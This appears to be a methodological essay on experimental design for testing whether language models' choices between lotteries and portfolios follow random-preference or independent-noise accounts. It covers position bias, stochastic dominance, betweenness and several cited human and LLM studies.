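This paragraph's argument is an inference from how language models work, not an experimental finding. When a model answers in one token without reasoning, the network's calculation is deterministic. Wasson and colleagues note that an identical prompt always returns identical values. Chance enters only when the sampler picks the token, after the network has finished, so there is no step at which the model could draw an ordering and then apply it to the options. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) defines its mixture model for any individual, "whether human, animal, or LLM", that samples at random from transitive preferences. One-token answers can fit this definition only in the "as if" sense. The network's calculation may reproduce fixed weights on orderings, so that its probabilities on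 different menus fit together as though someone had drawn orderings with those weights.

The "as if" reading is still worth testing because it makes the same predictions as a literal draw. If a model chooses one lottery over another 70% of the time, and still does so when both chances of winning are cut to a quarter of their original values, a developer can use that regularity without knowing how the network produces it.

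Something closer to a literal draw of preferences could happen in two places. One is sampled reasoning, where the tokens sampled early influence everything that comes after. The other is variation in the prompt. If one user introduces herself as a retired teacher and another as a day trader, the model may rank the same lotteries differently for each. Here the draw takes place outside the model, in the mix of people who use it. That variation may matter for deciding which account fits a deployed assistant, but it has to be studied separately from why the model's choices vary on one fixed prompt.

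### Position, labels and wording

A random-preference model uses the same weights on every menu. If the wording changes between menus, the weights may change with it, and a violation could reflect the wording instead of the options. This effect can be large. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact table instead of full sentences, their estimate of Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. An experimenter should therefore use one template for the whole study, then repeat the study with a second template to see whether the conclusion holds.

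Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two short scenes was worse, with each scene violating one of seven moral principles. Because one option in a prompt has to come first, they presented each pair in both orders, which is the usual form of *counterbalancing*. The 21 pairs came in six blocks of differing severity. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles or changed which sets of three violated transitivity. In one of Grok's blocks, it moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least serious.

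Position matters most when the options are close in value. Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same slot in both layouts, which means position had decided the choice. Pooled over seven open models, this never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally good by the fitted utility.

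Averaging over the two orders can correct for position, but averaging the percentages can mislead. Suppose a model's log-odds for A over B are 0.85, which gives 70%, and being listed first adds 2 to an option's log-odds. With A first, the log-odds are 2.85 and the model chooses A 94.5% of the time. With A second, they are −1.15 and it chooses A 24% of the time. The average of the two percentages is 59%, but the average of the two log-odds is 0.85, which recovers the 70%. Buchanan and Foster therefore correct for position in log-odds.

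The correction assumes that position adds the same amount to the log-odds whichever option comes first. This is natural in a logistic noise model, but a random-preference model gives no reason to expect it, so correcting the data this way slightly favours one of the accounts under test. The amount also varies from menu to menu. For Qwen 3 8B, Buchanan and Foster estimated it at +0.30 on one set of menus and −0.97 on a random selection. It is safer to run each test separately on the data from each order and treat the corrected figures as a supplement.

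If the first option is always labeled A, swapping two options changes both their positions and their labels, so a preference for the letter A can't be distinguished from a preference for whichever option comes first. Presenting the pair in four layouts, so that each option appears in each position under each label, separates the two effects.

Randomizing the order of the options or the wording on each call and then pooling the answers can create variability that no single condition shows. Suppose a model always ranks x, y, z under one wording and always ranks z, y, x under another. Its choices never vary within either wording, but if the two wordings are used equally often, the pooled data show every pair at 50%. A random-preference model with two equally likely orderings predicts the same rates, even though the only random draw was the experimenter's choice of wording. Pooling can also produce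 a stable ranking that appears in none of the separate conditions, so each condition should be analysed before any are combined.

### Finding pairs the model is unsure about

If a model chooses the same option on every call, in every version of a test, both accounts describe it equally well, because a single ordering with no noise is a special case of each. Decisive models produce a lot of such data. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, GPT-5.2's choices all followed one ranking with a probability of at least 90% in half of its 12 sets of 21 pairs.

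In a logistic model, one sampled answer gives information about the utility gap in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability. This product is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 70% and 0.0099 at 99%, so it takes about 21 calls at 99% to match one call at 70%. Buchanan and Foster recommend collecting sampled data in two waves. The first spreads a few calls over a wide range of menus, and the second concentrates on menus near the indifference point found in the first wave.

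Lotteries make this easy because the experimenter can change the amounts in small steps. Suppose the chooser with square-root utilities faces the gamble on $100 against a certain payment of $10, $25, $40, $55 or $70. With the noise set as before, it takes the certain money 24%, 50%, 70%, 82% and 90% of the time. The second wave would then use amounts around $30 to $60. The $25 payment is a poor test of scaling because the utility gap there is zero and stays zero when the chances of winning shrink, so both accounts predict 50% before and after. Jokes and moral dilemmas can't be adjusted in small steps, so the experimenter has to screen many pairs and keep those with mixed answers.

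The test should not reuse the screening answers. If a pair passed because 14 of its 20 pilot calls favoured A, some of that 70% is probably luck, and new calls will tend to fall back towards the pair's true value. Comparing the pilot 70% with a figure from a scaled-down pair that was not selected for its result would produce a drop even if the true probabilities were the same.

Experimenters who can read token probabilities can detect differences that a small sample of answers would miss. Buchanan and Foster's position-corrected log-odds averaged 6.1 on menus where one portfolio was plainly better and 4.2 on menus that traded return against risk. These correspond to choice probabilities of 99.8% and 98.5%, which are too close to distinguish with a few dozen sampled answers. But a lapse rate of 2% or 3% would hide differences that small, so moderate probabilities are still better evidence.

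### Keeping the combinations of answers

Most studies reduce their data to one proportion per pair. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* that people's choices between gambles fit a mixture of transitive orderings. Their test used such proportions and assumed that repeated answers were independent. Birnbaum (2011) replied in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that reducing the data this way discards information needed to identify a mixture.

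In Birnbaum's examples, a person answers 100 blocks of questions, and each block includes all three pairs from x, y and z. The table shows two of these examples, with the options renamed.

| Answers within a block | Blocks, first person | Blocks, second person |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the ordering x, y, z | 33 | 0 |
| Follow the ordering z, x, y | 33 | 0 |
| Follow the ordering y, z, x | 34 | 0 |
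| Cycle: x over y, y over z, z over x | 0 | 66 |
| Cycle: y over x, z over y, x over z | 0 | 34 |
| *Share choosing x over y* | 66% | 66% |
| *Share choosing y over z* | 67% | 66% |
| *Share choosing x over z* | 33% | 34% |

The first person's choices are transitive in every block and the second person's in none, but their choice proportions are almost identical and both sets satisfy the triangle condition, so a test that uses only the proportions cannot tell the two people apart.

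Birnbaum preferred the *true and error* model, in which a person has one set of true preferences within a block and each answer has some chance of being an error. Asking the same question twice in a block lets us estimate the error rate. If the true preference is for A in a fraction q of blocks and the error rate is e, both answers are A with probability q(1 − e)² + (1 − q)e², and the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). The next table applies this to our 70/30 chooser.

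| Source of the 70% | A both times | One of each | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always truly preferred, 30% errors | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Ordering redrawn at every question, no errors | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Ordering drawn once per block, no errors | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Ordering drawn once per block, A in 75% of blocks, 10% errors | 61% | 18% | 21% |

Birnbaum also disputed the assumption that a person's repeated answers are independent. In the data of Regenwetter and colleagues, 15 of 18 participants gave more similar answers in repetitions close together than in those far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted during the study. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the assumption in *Reply*, arguing that the tests of independence Birnbaum published in 2012 had unknown false-positive rates and did not replicate within participants.

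Regenwetter and colleagues had to assume independence for people, and that assumption is disputed. With a language model, independence holds by design when each call starts a new conversation, as long as the prompt, settings and model stay the same. Keeping the model the same requires an identifier that points to a fixed version. The dates of the calls are worth recording too, in case the provider changes something anyway.

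Independence doesn't answer Birnbaum's objection about mixtures, though, because combinations of independent answers add no information beyond the choice proportions. If someone groups separate calls about the three pairs into sets of three, the Condorcet mixture yields a cycle in a third of the sets because each answer uses a new draw, even though every ordering drawn is transitive.

Combinations of answers become informative when the answers share a context in which an ordering could persist, but within one conversation a model can also copy its earlier answers. A possible solution, proposed here and not an established method, is to sample one opening passage in which the model discusses how it weighs certainty against larger winnings, then copy that passage into a separate conversation for each question. The answers would share whatever the passage committed the model to, but the model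 couldn't see its other answers. Repeating this with many sampled passages would show whether answers that share a passage agree more often than answers that don't. The result would apply to choices made after such a discussion and might not carry over to choices made without one.

Whatever the design, the experimenter should store each answer individually, with its full text and reasoning, the layout, the settings and an identifier for its conversation. Birnbaum could not determine which of his examples resembled Amos Tversky's 1969 data on intransitive choices, because only the proportions from Tversky's study had survived. The experimenter should also count refusals and unreadable answers separately.

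## Testing with options that are plainly worse: stochastic dominance

One lottery offers a 50% chance of $100, and another offers a 50% chance of $98. Both otherwise pay nothing. Each has a 50% chance of paying at least $10, at least $50, or at least any other positive amount up to $98. For amounts above $98 and up to $100, the first lottery still has a 50% chance and the second has none. The first stochastically dominates the second because its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower and is sometimes higher.

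Anyone who prefers more money to less ranks the $100 lottery higher, whatever their attitude to risk, because its expected utility is half of u($100) and the other lottery's is half of u($98). A model that picks the $98 lottery *violates* dominance, and the two accounts predict different rates of violation.

### Predicted violation rates

If a random-preference model admits only orderings that respect dominance, every ordering it can draw puts the $100 lottery first. The predicted violation rate is therefore zero, even if the second lottery pays $99.99. Adding a 4% lapse rate raises the predicted rate to 2%, however much the lotteries differ.

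An independent-noise model does respond to the difference. Let the utility of a lottery be its expected value and let the noise be logistic with a scale of $5. The violation rate is then

P(worse over better) = 1 / (1 + exp(gap/5)),

where the gap is the difference in expected value. The $98 lottery is worth $49 against $50, a gap of $1, and 1/(1 + exp(0.2)) is 45%. If the worse lottery pays $90 instead, the gap is $5 and the rate is 27%. If it pays $60, the gap is $20 and the rate is 2%. As the gap shrinks to nothing, the exponential approaches 1 and the rate approaches one half.

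| Model | Worse lottery pays $98 | Worse lottery pays $90 | Worse lottery pays $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random preference, orderings that respect dominance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same with 4% lapses | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Identical independent noise | 45% | 27% | 2% |
| The same with 4% lapses | 45% | 28% | 4% |

At a gap of $20, noise without lapses and random preference with lapses both predict a 2% violation rate, so an experiment that uses only large gaps can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ in how fast the violation rate climbs as the two lotteries become more alike.

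An experimenter who reads token probabilities can look for the same slope in log-odds. A language model's sampling rule gives every token some positive probability, so the worse lottery's probability is never exactly zero. Under the noise model, the log-odds in favour of the better lottery are proportional to the gap, at 0.2, 1 and 4 for the three gaps. Under random preference with 4% lapses, they are 3.9 at every gap.

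A random-preference model that admits every ordering makes no prediction here, since it can match any rates that noise on the options produces.

### Pairs with the same gap and no dominance

A low violation rate is not enough to reject the noise account, because the model may have very little noise. With a noise scale of 10 cents instead of $5, the predicted violation rate at a gap of $1 is less than 0.01%. The experimenter also has to show that the same model is noisy when neither option dominates.

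For this comparison, the experimenter can offer a choice between the 50% chance of $100 and a certain $49, $45 or $30. The gaps in expected value are again $1, $5 and $20, so the noise model predicts that the certain sum is chosen 45%, 27% and 2% of the time, the same rates as for the dominated lottery.

Random preference can produce the same three figures. Each ordering ranks some certain sum equal to the gamble, and that sum is lower for a cautious ordering and higher for a bold one. If these sums follow a logistic curve centred on $50 with a scale of $5, the model draws an ordering whose sum is below $49, and so takes the certain $49, 45% of the time. The other two figures follow in the same way. The two accounts fit these choices equally well, but for the $98 lottery random utility predicts 45% and random preference predicts zero.

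Matching pairs by expected value assumes that expected value is the model's utility, and it may not be. A design that needs no such assumption starts by finding the certain sum that the model chooses half the time against the $98 lottery. In any independent-noise model, that sum and the $98 lottery have the same utility. The $100 lottery must then beat the certain sum exactly as often as it beats the $98 lottery, since

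F(v($100 lottery) − v(certain sum)) = F(v($100 lottery) − v($98 lottery)).

In the example, random utility predicts that the model will choose the $100 lottery 55% of the time, whether the alternative is the certain $49 or the $98 lottery. Random preference can also predict 55% against the certain $49, but it predicts 100% against the $98 lottery.

### What people do, and the noise theorists' replies

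Loomes and Sugden's 1998 experiment included five pairs in which one lottery dominated the other, usually by giving a 5-point higher chance of the best payoff and a 5-point lower chance of the worst. Loomes and colleagues report that the 92 participants chose the dominated lottery in 13 of 920 cases, or 1.4%. On the other 40 pairs, if people's two answers were independent, the 18.4% switching rate described earlier implies that they picked their less favoured option at least 10% of the time on average. The differences in expected value were mostly smaller in the dominance pairs, so simple noise should produce at least as many errors there. Random preference with a lapse rate of about 3% would account for the 13 cases.

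A larger set of human choices shows a similar pattern. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) compares how often people chose the dominant option in each dominance pair with how often they chose the more popular option in every pair without dominance. Under simple noise, many dominance pairs with nearly identical options should have rates closer to 50% than an easy trade-off does. Among lottery problems, only 10% of the dominance pairs had a significantly lower rate than at least one pair without dominance, and fewer than 2% had a lower rate than more than 5% of those pairs.

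Defenders of fixed valuations have two replies. The first is that people discard transparently dominated options before valuing the rest, as in the editing phase of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. Loomes and colleagues accept that this would answer the objection if dominance were the noise model's only failure. A language model that reasons before answering could similarly identify and discard a dominated option in its written reasoning.

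The second reply is to let the amount of noise depend on the pair of options. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) discuss models of this kind by Pavlo Blavatskyy and Nathaniel Wilcox in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*. Wilcox's model scales the noise to the range of payoffs, but this alone doesn't remove the violations. The payoffs in all three of our dominance pairs run from $0 to $100, so the noise stays the same size while the gap between the options shrinks.

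A rule similar to Blavatskyy's does prevent choices of dominated lotteries. For any two lotteries, it constructs a *common floor*, a lottery whose chance of paying at least any given amount is the smaller of their two chances. It subtracts the floor's expected value from each lottery's, raises the two remainders to the fifth power, and chooses each lottery with probability proportional to the result. For a certain $45 against a 50% chance of $100, the floor is a 50% chance of $45, worth $22.50. The remainders are $22.50 and $27.50, so the rule chooses the certain sum 27% of the time. It would choose a certain $49 45% of the time and a certain $30 1% of the time.

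When one lottery dominates the other, the floor is the dominated lottery, so its remainder is zero and the rule never selects it. This chooser has one fixed valuation, expected value, yet its predictions match those of the random-preference model to within about a percentage point on all six pairs. A flat violation rate near zero therefore rejects identical independent noise, but it can't distinguish random preference from a noise model built to respect dominance. The noise model in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* is similarly hard to distinguish from random preference with lapses, because both predict a constant choice rate across dominance pairs.

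Separate evidence also supports the rebuilt models' assumption that noise depends on the pair of options. Butler and colleagues had 138 students choose repeatedly between lotteries, some offering a good chance of £10 and one offering a 25% chance of £40. Choices involving the £40 lottery looked noisier when the alternatives were certain sums, but choices involving the safer £10 lotteries looked noisier when the alternatives were even riskier gambles. Independent noise attached to each lottery can't produce both results. Blavatskyy's model and random preference could each reproduce the pattern, but Wilcox's model could not.

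### Twelve language models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested a related kind of dominance in language models in June 2026. They asked models to choose between two portfolios with a one-token answer. Each portfolio was described by its annual expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns spread around the average. For example, one option might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, which gave 170 portfolios. One portfolio *mean-risk dominates* another if it has a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation.

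All twelve models scored a perfect 1.000 on these pairs. The seven with open weights did so under three wordings of the question. When Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt two specific attitudes to risk, both new versions also scored 1.000.

A model can score 1.000 and still sometimes choose the dominated portfolio, because the index counts a pair as a success whenever the dominating portfolio gets the higher probability after correction for position. A probability of 51% counts the same as 99.9%. An independent-noise model with a 45% violation rate would also score 1.000, because it always gives the better option a probability above half. The index therefore can't distinguish the two accounts.

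Buchanan and Foster's estimates indicate how much the index could conceal. They fitted each model's utility as the expected return minus β times the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation, with a factor κ that converts utility gaps into log-odds. They estimated β and κ from pairs without dominance. Applying the fitted values to pairs with dominance gives the violation rates that a fixed valuation with logistic noise would predict. The rates in the table are these extrapolations, not measurements.

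| Model | 10% return, 20% deviation vs 9%, 25% | 12% return, 20% deviation vs 6%, 40% | 18% return, 10% deviation vs 2%, 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 35% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 14% | 1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 38% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The last column compares the best portfolio in the experiment with the worst, and the fitted Llama 3.1 8B would still choose the worst almost a fifth of the time. If its measured probabilities on dominance pairs are far more one-sided than these figures, dominance has an effect of its own, but if they are close, the model treats dominance like any other utility gap. Buchanan and Foster found higher average log-odds on dominance pairs, but those pairs also had wider utility gaps, so the finding fits either explanation.

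The models did much worse on the two checks described earlier, one with the same portfolio under both labels and one with an added third portfolio worse than the other two. In the last column of the table, a value of 1 means that adding the third portfolio did not change the odds between the original two.

| Model | Average share for the favoured label, identical portfolios | Stability of odds after adding a dominated portfolio |
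|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 0.763 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 96% | 0.824 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 96% | 0.498 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 99% | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o | over 99% | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | over 99% | 0.586 |
| Qwen 3 14B | over 99% | 0.322 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | over 99% | 0.802 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | over 99% | 0.503 |
| Gemma 4 31B | over 99% | 0.122 |

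Position decided 14% of the trade-off comparisons in the open models, according to Buchanan and Foster's appendix. This contradicts their reason for playing down the position bias, which is that it affects only choices between identical portfolios, where it does no harm.

The identical-portfolio check also matters for the slope test, because an identical pair is a dominance pair with a gap of zero. In that check, four of the seven open models gave one label about 96% or more of the probability, yet position decided none of the open models' 1,260 dominance comparisons. For those four, position must begin to matter at some gap between zero and the gaps in those comparisons. Suppose the first-listed option gains 2 in log-odds and the gap is worth only 0.2. An independent-noise model would then choose the worse lottery, the $98 one, 86% of the time when it is listed first and 10% of the time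 when it is listed second. Analysing each order separately therefore matters most at small gaps.

### Why mean-risk dominance is not stochastic dominance

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models "uniformly respect stochastic dominance", but their pairs don't test it. A certain $12 has a higher mean and lower risk than a lottery with equal chances of $20 and nothing, whose mean and standard deviation are both $10. Yet a risk-seeker whose utility is the square of the dollar amount values the certain sum at 144 and the lottery at 200, and is right to take the lottery. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge this when they define mean-risk dominance, noting that a risk-seeking expected-utility maximizer may prefer the riskier portfolio.

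Stochastic dominance doesn't imply mean-risk dominance either. A lottery with equal chances of $10 and $20 stochastically dominates a certain $10, since it never pays less and sometimes pays more. But it has a higher standard deviation, so it doesn't mean-risk dominate the certain $10.

A mean and a standard deviation don't determine the chance of reaching each payoff level. If returns follow a normal distribution, the portfolio with a 10% return and a 20% standard deviation has a 0.6% chance of returning more than 60%. The one with a 9% return and a 25% standard deviation has a 2.1% chance, so the first doesn't stochastically dominate it. One normal distribution stochastically dominates another only if the means differ and the standard deviations are equal. In all of Buchanan and Foster's dominance pairs, the better portfolio had the smaller standard deviation, so none of them would involve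 stochastic dominance if returns were normal.

A random-preference model restricted to expected utility can therefore allow some mean-risk violations by including a few risk-seeking orderings. This makes an absence of violations less informative, because the language models might simply be risk-averse. The experimenter could turn the task into a test of stochastic dominance by listing every payoff with its probability, or by saying that two portfolios have the same distribution of returns except that one always pays a percentage point more.

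### Other lottery studies of language models

*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a preregistered 2026 experiment, tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Separate calls asked each model which of two gambles it preferred and what selling price it would put on each. When the pairs traded a high chance of a modest payoff against a low chance of a large one, the choice and the prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. They rarely disagreed on the eight pairs in which one gamble dominated the other.

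The disagreement rate limits what the violation rate could have been, though it doesn't measure that rate directly. If a model chose the dominated gamble 45% of the time, its choices and prices would disagree at least 45% of the time, whatever prices it gave, because the two come from separate calls. A low disagreement rate therefore rules out near-random choice on those eight pairs. It doesn't show how the violation rate would change if the gap between the gambles were smaller.

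Another 2026 study, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, records how often models chose a gamble with a lower expected value than the certain alternative. GPT-5 nano did so on 0.2% of trials and GPT-5.2 on 2.6%, compared with 21.2% for Llama 3.1 70B and 53.6% for GPT-4o mini. These pairs involve a trade-off, so taking the worse gamble might reflect a taste for risk, noise or bad arithmetic. GPT-4o mini's rate is especially hard to interpret because it took the gamble 82.9% of the time when the gamble was worth more than the certain sum. It was clearly responding to value, but it also leaned heavily towards gambling. GPT-5 nano follows expected value so closely on these pairs that an experimenter would need much smaller gaps in expected value to find any variation to explain.

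### Transparent and disguised versions

Taste can't explain why a model chooses a dominated lottery, but the model may have failed to work out which lottery was worse. Researchers can check this by presenting the same pair in one form that makes the dominance obvious and in another that hides it.

Birnbaum devised a way to construct pairs of lotteries in which it is hard to see that one dominates the other. *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum, 2025) reports an experiment that used one of his pairs with 1,309 online participants. The better lottery pays £12 with probability 5%, £14 with probability 5% and £96 with probability 90%. The worse one pays £12 with probability 10%, £90 with probability 5% and £96 with probability 85%. The worse lottery was chosen by 68% of participants, and 71% chose the worse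 one in a second pair built the same way. A separate group saw the first pair with the payoffs split so that both lotteries had matching probabilities, and only 18% chose the worse one. Training people to convert one form into the other reduced violations of dominance by only 11 percentage points.

A rate of 68% is too high for any of the models in the table of predicted rates. The expected values, £87.70 and £87.30, are close enough for noise to bring the rate near one half, but neither noise nor lapses can push it past one half while the fixed valuation favours the better lottery. Birnbaum suggests that people give weight to each listed payoff, or branch, so splitting a branch in two increases its total weight. This favours the worse lottery, which has two high branches where the better one has two low branches. If so, the valuation itself violates dominance, and a random-preference model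 could match the data only by admitting orderings that depend on how a lottery is described.

The recipe is easy to adapt for language models. The starting lottery could pay $15 with probability 20% and $80 with probability 80%. Slightly raising the $15 payoff on part of its 20% probability makes the better lottery, and slightly lowering the $80 payoff on part of its 80% probability makes the worse one.

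| Version | Better lottery | Worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | $15 (10%), $18 (10%), $80 (80%) | $15 (20%), $75 (10%), $80 (70%) |
| Transparent | $15 (10%), $18 (10%), $80 (10%), $80 (70%) | $15 (10%), $15 (10%), $75 (10%), $80 (70%) |

The expected values are $67.30 and $66.50 in both versions. With the $5 noise scale, the independent-noise model predicts a violation rate of 46% in both. Random preference over orderings that respect dominance predicts zero in both, and so does the common-floor rule, since both depend only on the chances of the payoffs. The editing account predicts close to zero in the transparent version and about 46% in the disguised one, where the chooser has nothing obvious to discard. This is the only comparison in which the editing account and random preference make different predictions.

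If violations appear only in the disguised version, the experimenter still needs to check whether the model can do the arithmetic, for example by asking it in a separate conversation which lottery is more likely to pay at least $80, where the chances are 80% and 70%. The model should answer in the same format it used for the choice, because a model that gets the answer right after a paragraph of reasoning may get it wrong in a single token. If the model passes these checks and still picks the worse lottery more than half the time, arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, and a valuation like the one Birnbaum attributes to people becomes more plausible.

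Payoff histories are a poor way to disguise dominance because the sampled payoffs can favor the worse lottery. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave models either stated probabilities or lists of 20 or 100 payoffs sampled from the same lotteries. If an experimenter sampled 20 payoffs from the $100 lottery and 20 from the $98 lottery, the worse lottery would have the higher average in 44% of cases, and a model that chose it in those cases would be following the evidence it had.

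The amounts should also be new. Birnbaum's lotteries and the 1970s experiments on gambles and prices are widely discussed, so they may be in a model's training data. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* raises the possibility that the models had learned the pattern from such examples. A model that recognizes a well-known pair might repeat the textbook answer or mistake without comparing the lotteries. Generating dozens of pairs from the recipe with arbitrary amounts avoids this and also gives the experimenter the range of gaps needed to measure the slope.

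## Testing with mixed lotteries: betweenness

A betweenness test gives the model an option that every expected-utility ordering ranks in the middle, whereas a dominance test uses one that every sensible ordering ranks last. If a coin toss decides whether the chooser gets A, the certain $40, or B, the even chance of $100, then before the toss the chooser has a 50% chance of $40, a 25% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of nothing. This lottery, M, is a *probability mixture* of A and B. The chance of getting A, written m, is one half here but could be anything between 0 and 1.

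Expected utility is an average over payoffs, so the value of a mixture is an average of the values of its two ingredients:

v(M) = m × v(A) + (1 − m) × v(B).

The square-root chooser values A at 6.32 and B at 5, and therefore M at 5.66. Subtracting gives the two gaps that matter:

v(A) − v(M) = (1 − m) × (v(A) − v(B))

v(M) − v(B) = m × (v(A) − v(B)).

The mixture M divides the utility gap between A and B into two smaller gaps with the same sign. A chooser with independent noise reverses its choices more often when the gap is smaller. A chooser who draws an ordering and applies it without error responds only to the gap's sign, so smaller gaps don't make its reversals more frequent.

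### Pairs that include the mixture

Take the random-preference model first, and admit only expected-utility orderings. If an ordering puts A above B, it ranks the three lotteries A, M, B. If it puts B above A, it ranks them B, M, A. The orderings that put A above M are therefore exactly the ones that put A above B, and the same goes for the orderings that put M above B. Adding up their weights gives

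P(A over M) = P(A over B) = P(M over B).

Adeney (2026) notes the first of these equalities in *Motivating Mixtures* and gives the same reason, that the model depends on the ranking of the utilities, not the distance between them.

With identical independent noise, the three probabilities are not all equal. Suppose the utility gap between A and B is 2, in units of the noise scale, and the noise is logistic. Then A beats B with probability F(2), or 88%. An equal mixture M halves the gap, so A beats M and M beats B with probability F(1) each, or 73%. Other mixtures divide the gap unequally.

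| Chance of getting A within M | A over M, independent noise | M over B, independent noise | Both pairs, random expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82% | 62% | 88% |
| 50% | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| 75% | 62% | 82% | 88% |
| 90% | 55% | 86% | 88% |

In the last row, M is nearly the same lottery as A, so the noisy chooser picks A 55% of the time, close to chance. The random-preference chooser still picks A 88% of the time, and would do so even if M were 99.9% A. Lapses don't obscure this difference much, because choice probabilities that are equal without lapses stay equal with them.

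For an equal mixture M, the gap between P(A over B) and P(A over M) peaks at 15 percentage points, when A is chosen over B about 90% of the time. The gap is 10 points when A is chosen 70% of the time, and under 3 points at 55%. Keeping only pairs near indifference would therefore remove most of this test's power, although it is usually good advice.

Logistic noise also predicts that the log-odds of A over M and of M over B add up to the log-odds of A over B, wherever M's value falls, because the two gaps in value add up to the whole gap. Testing this is safer than testing whether A beats an equal mixture as often as the mixture beats B. Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, proves that independent noise around a valuation can break that equality even if the valuation always ranks mixtures in between. One of his examples values a lottery at the chance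 of avoiding the worst payoff, divided by one plus the chance of the middle payoff. With payoffs of $0, $40 and $100, a certain $40 is worth 0.5 and a 30% chance of $100 is worth 0.3. Their equal mixture is worth 0.65/1.5, or 0.43, which is closer to the value of the certain $40. If the log-odds of the certain $40 over the gamble are again 2, the certain $40 beats the mixture 66% of the time and the mixture beats the gamble 79% of the time, and the log-odds for these two choices still add up to 2.

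Some fixed valuations pass the pairs test as well as random expected utility does. M, the equal mixture of A and B, is more like A than B is. If the noise in a comparison is proportional to the difference between the options, it shrinks as fast as the utility gap, and the choice probabilities stay the same. This happens with the common-floor rule from the dominance tests. For A against B, the floor is a 50% chance of $40, worth $20, which leaves remainders of $20 and $30. For A against M, the floor is a 75% chance of $40, worth $30, which leaves $10 and $15. The remainders for M against B are also $10 and $15. The rule depends only on the ratio of the remainders, so it picks the first option 12% of the time in all three pairs. Equal probabilities are therefore evidence against noise that is the same size in every comparison, but not against the common-floor rule. They are also evidence against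 noise scaled to the payoff range, since payoffs run from $0 to $100 in all three pairs.

### Offering all three at once

The second test puts A, B and M on one menu. An expected-utility ordering ranks M between A and B, so the random-preference model never picks M, whatever the weights on its orderings. (An ordering that is exactly indifferent between A and B could pick M, but such orderings have no weight when attitudes to risk are spread continuously.)

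With Gumbel noise and a utility gap of 2 between A and B, the Luce values are exp(2) = 7.39 for A, exp(1) = 2.72 for M and exp(0) = 1 for B. Dividing each by their total gives choice probabilities of 67% for A, 24% for M and 9% for B. If M had a 24% chance of being picked on every call, it would be absent from all 20 calls in a run about 0.4% of the time, so even a small experiment can be informative.

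This test works best when the language model finds A and B nearly equal, which is where the pairs test is weakest. Noise gives M a share of 31% for the 70/30 pair and a third if A and B are equally good, while random expected utility gives it nothing in either case. The experimenter should therefore use a pair that the model finds nearly equal for the menu of three, and a pair that it splits about 90/10 for the pairs test. The analysis should also allow for lapses, because a third of them land on M. A 4% lapse rate would give M a share of 1.3% even under random expected utility, which is easy to tell from 31% in a few dozen calls but not from zero.

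The test goes back to Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, whose 1963 work applied random orderings to wagers. They published the models and the test procedure in one paper and the experiment in another, which Becker and DeGroot (1974) reprinted in *An Experimental Study of Some Stochastic Models for Wagers*. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) cites the experiment as support for preferences that favour mixtures, which suggests that participants picked the middle wagers that random expected utility rules out. The citation doesn't include how often they did so, though. Noise around an ordinary expected-utility valuation would be enough to explain participants taking an equal mixture in a quarter of their choices, but if they took it in most of their choices, that valuation would have to be rejected.

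Gul and Pesendorfer later turned the prediction into an axiom. Their *extremeness* condition says that a lottery has zero probability of being chosen if it is not an extreme point of the menu, which in this case means that it is a mixture of other lotteries on offer. They prove that choice probabilities come from a random expected-utility model if and only if they satisfy extremeness, regularity, a technical continuity condition and a condition called *linearity*. Linearity says that blending every option on a menu with the same lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The pairs test is a special case. Blend both A and B with A, and the menu becomes A and M. Blend both with B, and it becomes M and B. (Blend both with a lottery that pays nothing, and the result is the common ratio test.)

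The two conditions serve different purposes. The common-floor rule satisfies the pairwise consequences of linearity, but it is defined only for pairs and gives no share for M in larger menus unless someone extends it. A defender of fixed valuations with comparison noise would have to choose that extension before seeing the data. Otherwise, the menu of three could not test the account.

### Patterns in two answers

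Many experiments on people asked each participant to choose between A and M and between M and B, then counted the combinations of answers. Two of the four combinations are consistent with betweenness. Picking A and then M gives the ordering A, M, B, and picking M and then B gives the reverse. Picking M both times looks like a liking for mixtures, and picking it neither time looks like an aversion to them.

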